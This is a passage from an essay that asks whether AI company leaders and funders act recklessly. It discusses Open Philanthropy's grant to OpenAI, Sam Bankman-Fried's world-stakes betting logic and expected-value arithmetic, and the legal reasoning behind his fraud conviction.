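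Other dangerous industries face a much stricter standard. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor core below about one in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill far fewer people than an AI catastrophe on the scale Amodei describes.

The best argument against the charge of recklessness is that the leaders may honestly believe their participation lowers the risk, and they might be right. They publish safety research and have sometimes stopped when their own tests went badly. On Alexander and Ferzan's account, recklessness depends on the risk a person believes she is taking, so someone who sincerely thinks she is reducing the danger isn't reckless.

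The strength of that defence depends on how carefully the belief was formed. Founders who stand to gain wealth, fame and influence from going ahead have a strong motive to believe that the world needs them in the race. Sutskever and Brockman noticed the effect of money on their own judgement in 2017, when the sums were tiny by later standards. It therefore seems too simple to call everyone who builds frontier AI reckless, but the charge fits a leader who quotes a double-digit risk of catastrophe, can't show that his company reduces it, and resists giving anyone else the power to refuse.

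### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Donors had to judge AI developers too. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help shape its approach to safety and governance. The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

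Benjamin Hoffman criticised the grant within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). The $30 million was about 3 per cent of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI had announced. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have offered the seat in exchange for something else, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI.

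His arithmetic was wrong, though he couldn't have known it. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everybody else. Musk had told his colleagues to announce $1 billion in funding, partly to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google, and had offered to cover whatever others didn't give. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts his actual contribution at $38 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore more than a fifth of all donations, which makes it more likely both that OpenAI wanted the money and that the grant helped a young AI company grow.

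Open Philanthropy did gain influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, when his wife helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. But that was the first time the directors had used their power against him, and he was soon reinstated. The foundation had therefore paid for much less influence than a board seat formally gives.

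*A tale of two Sams* questions the broader strategy of sending concerned people into AI companies to nudge them towards safety, since many of those people quit in frustration. Saunders, for example, helped to secure a commitment about releasing dangerous models, but then resigned because he no longer trusted the leadership. The grant may have led to several years of such small improvements. It is hard to say whether they outweigh whatever the money and the endorsement added to the race, and Open Philanthropy's good motives don't help to answer that.

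### Bankman-Fried's aims

Sam Bankman-Fried gave away more money, and more of what he spent belonged to other people. As a student he took up "earning to give", the idea that someone can do a lot of good by making as much money as possible and donating it. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. In 2022 he set up a fund for projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. That year he also led an investment round in Anthropic, in which FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million.

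Bankman-Fried's sincerity is less clear than it once seemed. Exame's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reports testimony by Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, that he thought his untidy hair and Toyota Corolla were useful for his image. A colleague said he himself used to time important visitors' arrivals so that they would find Bankman-Fried asleep on a beanbag beside his desk, although beds were available. After FTX collapsed, a reporter asked Bankman-Fried in a private exchange whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. He answered that much of it had been, though not all, and later said he had been talking about corporate public relations. He may well have wanted both to do good and to be admired for it.

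Anthropic's leaders were more cautious about Sam Bankman-Fried than many charities were. Dario Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him shares without voting rights. When FTX went bankrupt, it owned about 8 per cent of Anthropic. The administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what they had cost, and the money helped to repay customers. That profit doesn't excuse how Bankman-Fried paid for the shares.

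### A bet on the whole world

Bankman-Fried also described the risks he would take to do good. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world, by adding a second Earth somewhere, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats about the question's assumptions, and was willing to keep playing. According to Exame, he gave a similar answer elsewhere that year about staking the world on a coin toss if winning would do twice as much good as losing would do harm.

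Let the present world be worth 1. One round is then worth

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02,

an expected gain of 2 per cent. If the player stakes everything again each time he wins, the expected value after ten rounds is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, so it has risen by 22 per cent. But the world survives only if he wins all ten, and the probability of that is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12 per cent or one in 840. In that one case there are 1,024 worlds, enough to pull the average up. In the other 839 there is nothing. The longer he plays, the better the expected value looks and the closer the chance of survival gets to zero.

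Cowen raised this problem, and Bankman-Fried replied that the player might instead win his way to an enormously valuable existence. His reasoning has some merit. A person's second million dollars is usually worth less to him than his first, so he has reason to be cautious with his own fortune. But the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first, so a donor has less reason to be cautious. Bankman-Fried made roughly this point on Twitter in December 2020, when he wrote that the bets given by a standard formula were too small for him.

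For bets at these odds, that formula (the Kelly criterion) recommends staking 2 per cent of one's money each time. A donor can sensibly stake more if other donors will keep giving when he goes broke. If the stake is the world, nobody would be left to continue after a loss, and the world's inhabitants never agreed to the bet. They would also depend on his estimate of the odds. If the true chance of winning were 49 per cent instead of 51, each round would lower the expected value by 2 per cent, and ten rounds would lower it by about 18 per cent. An error of two percentage points is therefore enough to make the gamble bad even by his own standard, and few people can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that accurately.

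### Why the fraud was not mere recklessness

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, so FTX's failure cannot be explained only as an altruist taking this kind of bet with other people's money. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, later sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. According to the appeals court ruling described in Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), he spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while telling them it was safe.

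A person can be reckless without deceiving anybody. If FTX had told its customers that it would lend their deposits to a risky trading firm, and had then lost the money, Bankman-Fried might have been a reckless manager but not a fraudster on that account. Fraud requires an intention to deceive people in order to get their money or property. (Some American courts accept reckless indifference to whether a statement is true as a form of that intention, but taking a bad risk isn't enough.)

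The prosecutors didn't need to prove that he wanted anyone to end up poorer. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency and technology, explains that the Supreme Court settled this in 2025 in *Kousisis v. United States*. The contractor in that case had won public painting work by lying about where he would buy his supplies. This was fraud even if he did the painting properly, because he had used an important lie to get paid.

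Bankman-Fried argued that he believed FTX could cover its customers' withdrawals. The appeals court answered that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed he might return it (quoted in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, The Spokesman-Review).

He therefore intended to mislead his customers and use their money, but he may only have been reckless about whether they would lose it for good. If taking people's savings without their permission is itself a harm, he chose that harm as a means. That is closer to malice as defined here than to Carla's gamble, even though he probably bore his customers no ill will. Carla would be doing the same if she told farmers that her trials had found no danger so that they would pay for the microbe. Neither her hope of feeding millions nor his plan to give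 away the proceeds would change that.

The Second Circuit upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion on 12 June 2026, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he wants the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in fraud trials, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally "crushing fine". He has also requested a presidential pardon. If both the appeal and the pardon request fail, he will be eligible for release in 2044.

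At the sentencing in 2024, Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong but had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Kaplan also had to predict what Bankman-Fried would do if free. He recalled Ellison's testimony about the coin toss for the world and concluded there was a real risk that Bankman-Fried would some day be in a position to do something very bad again.
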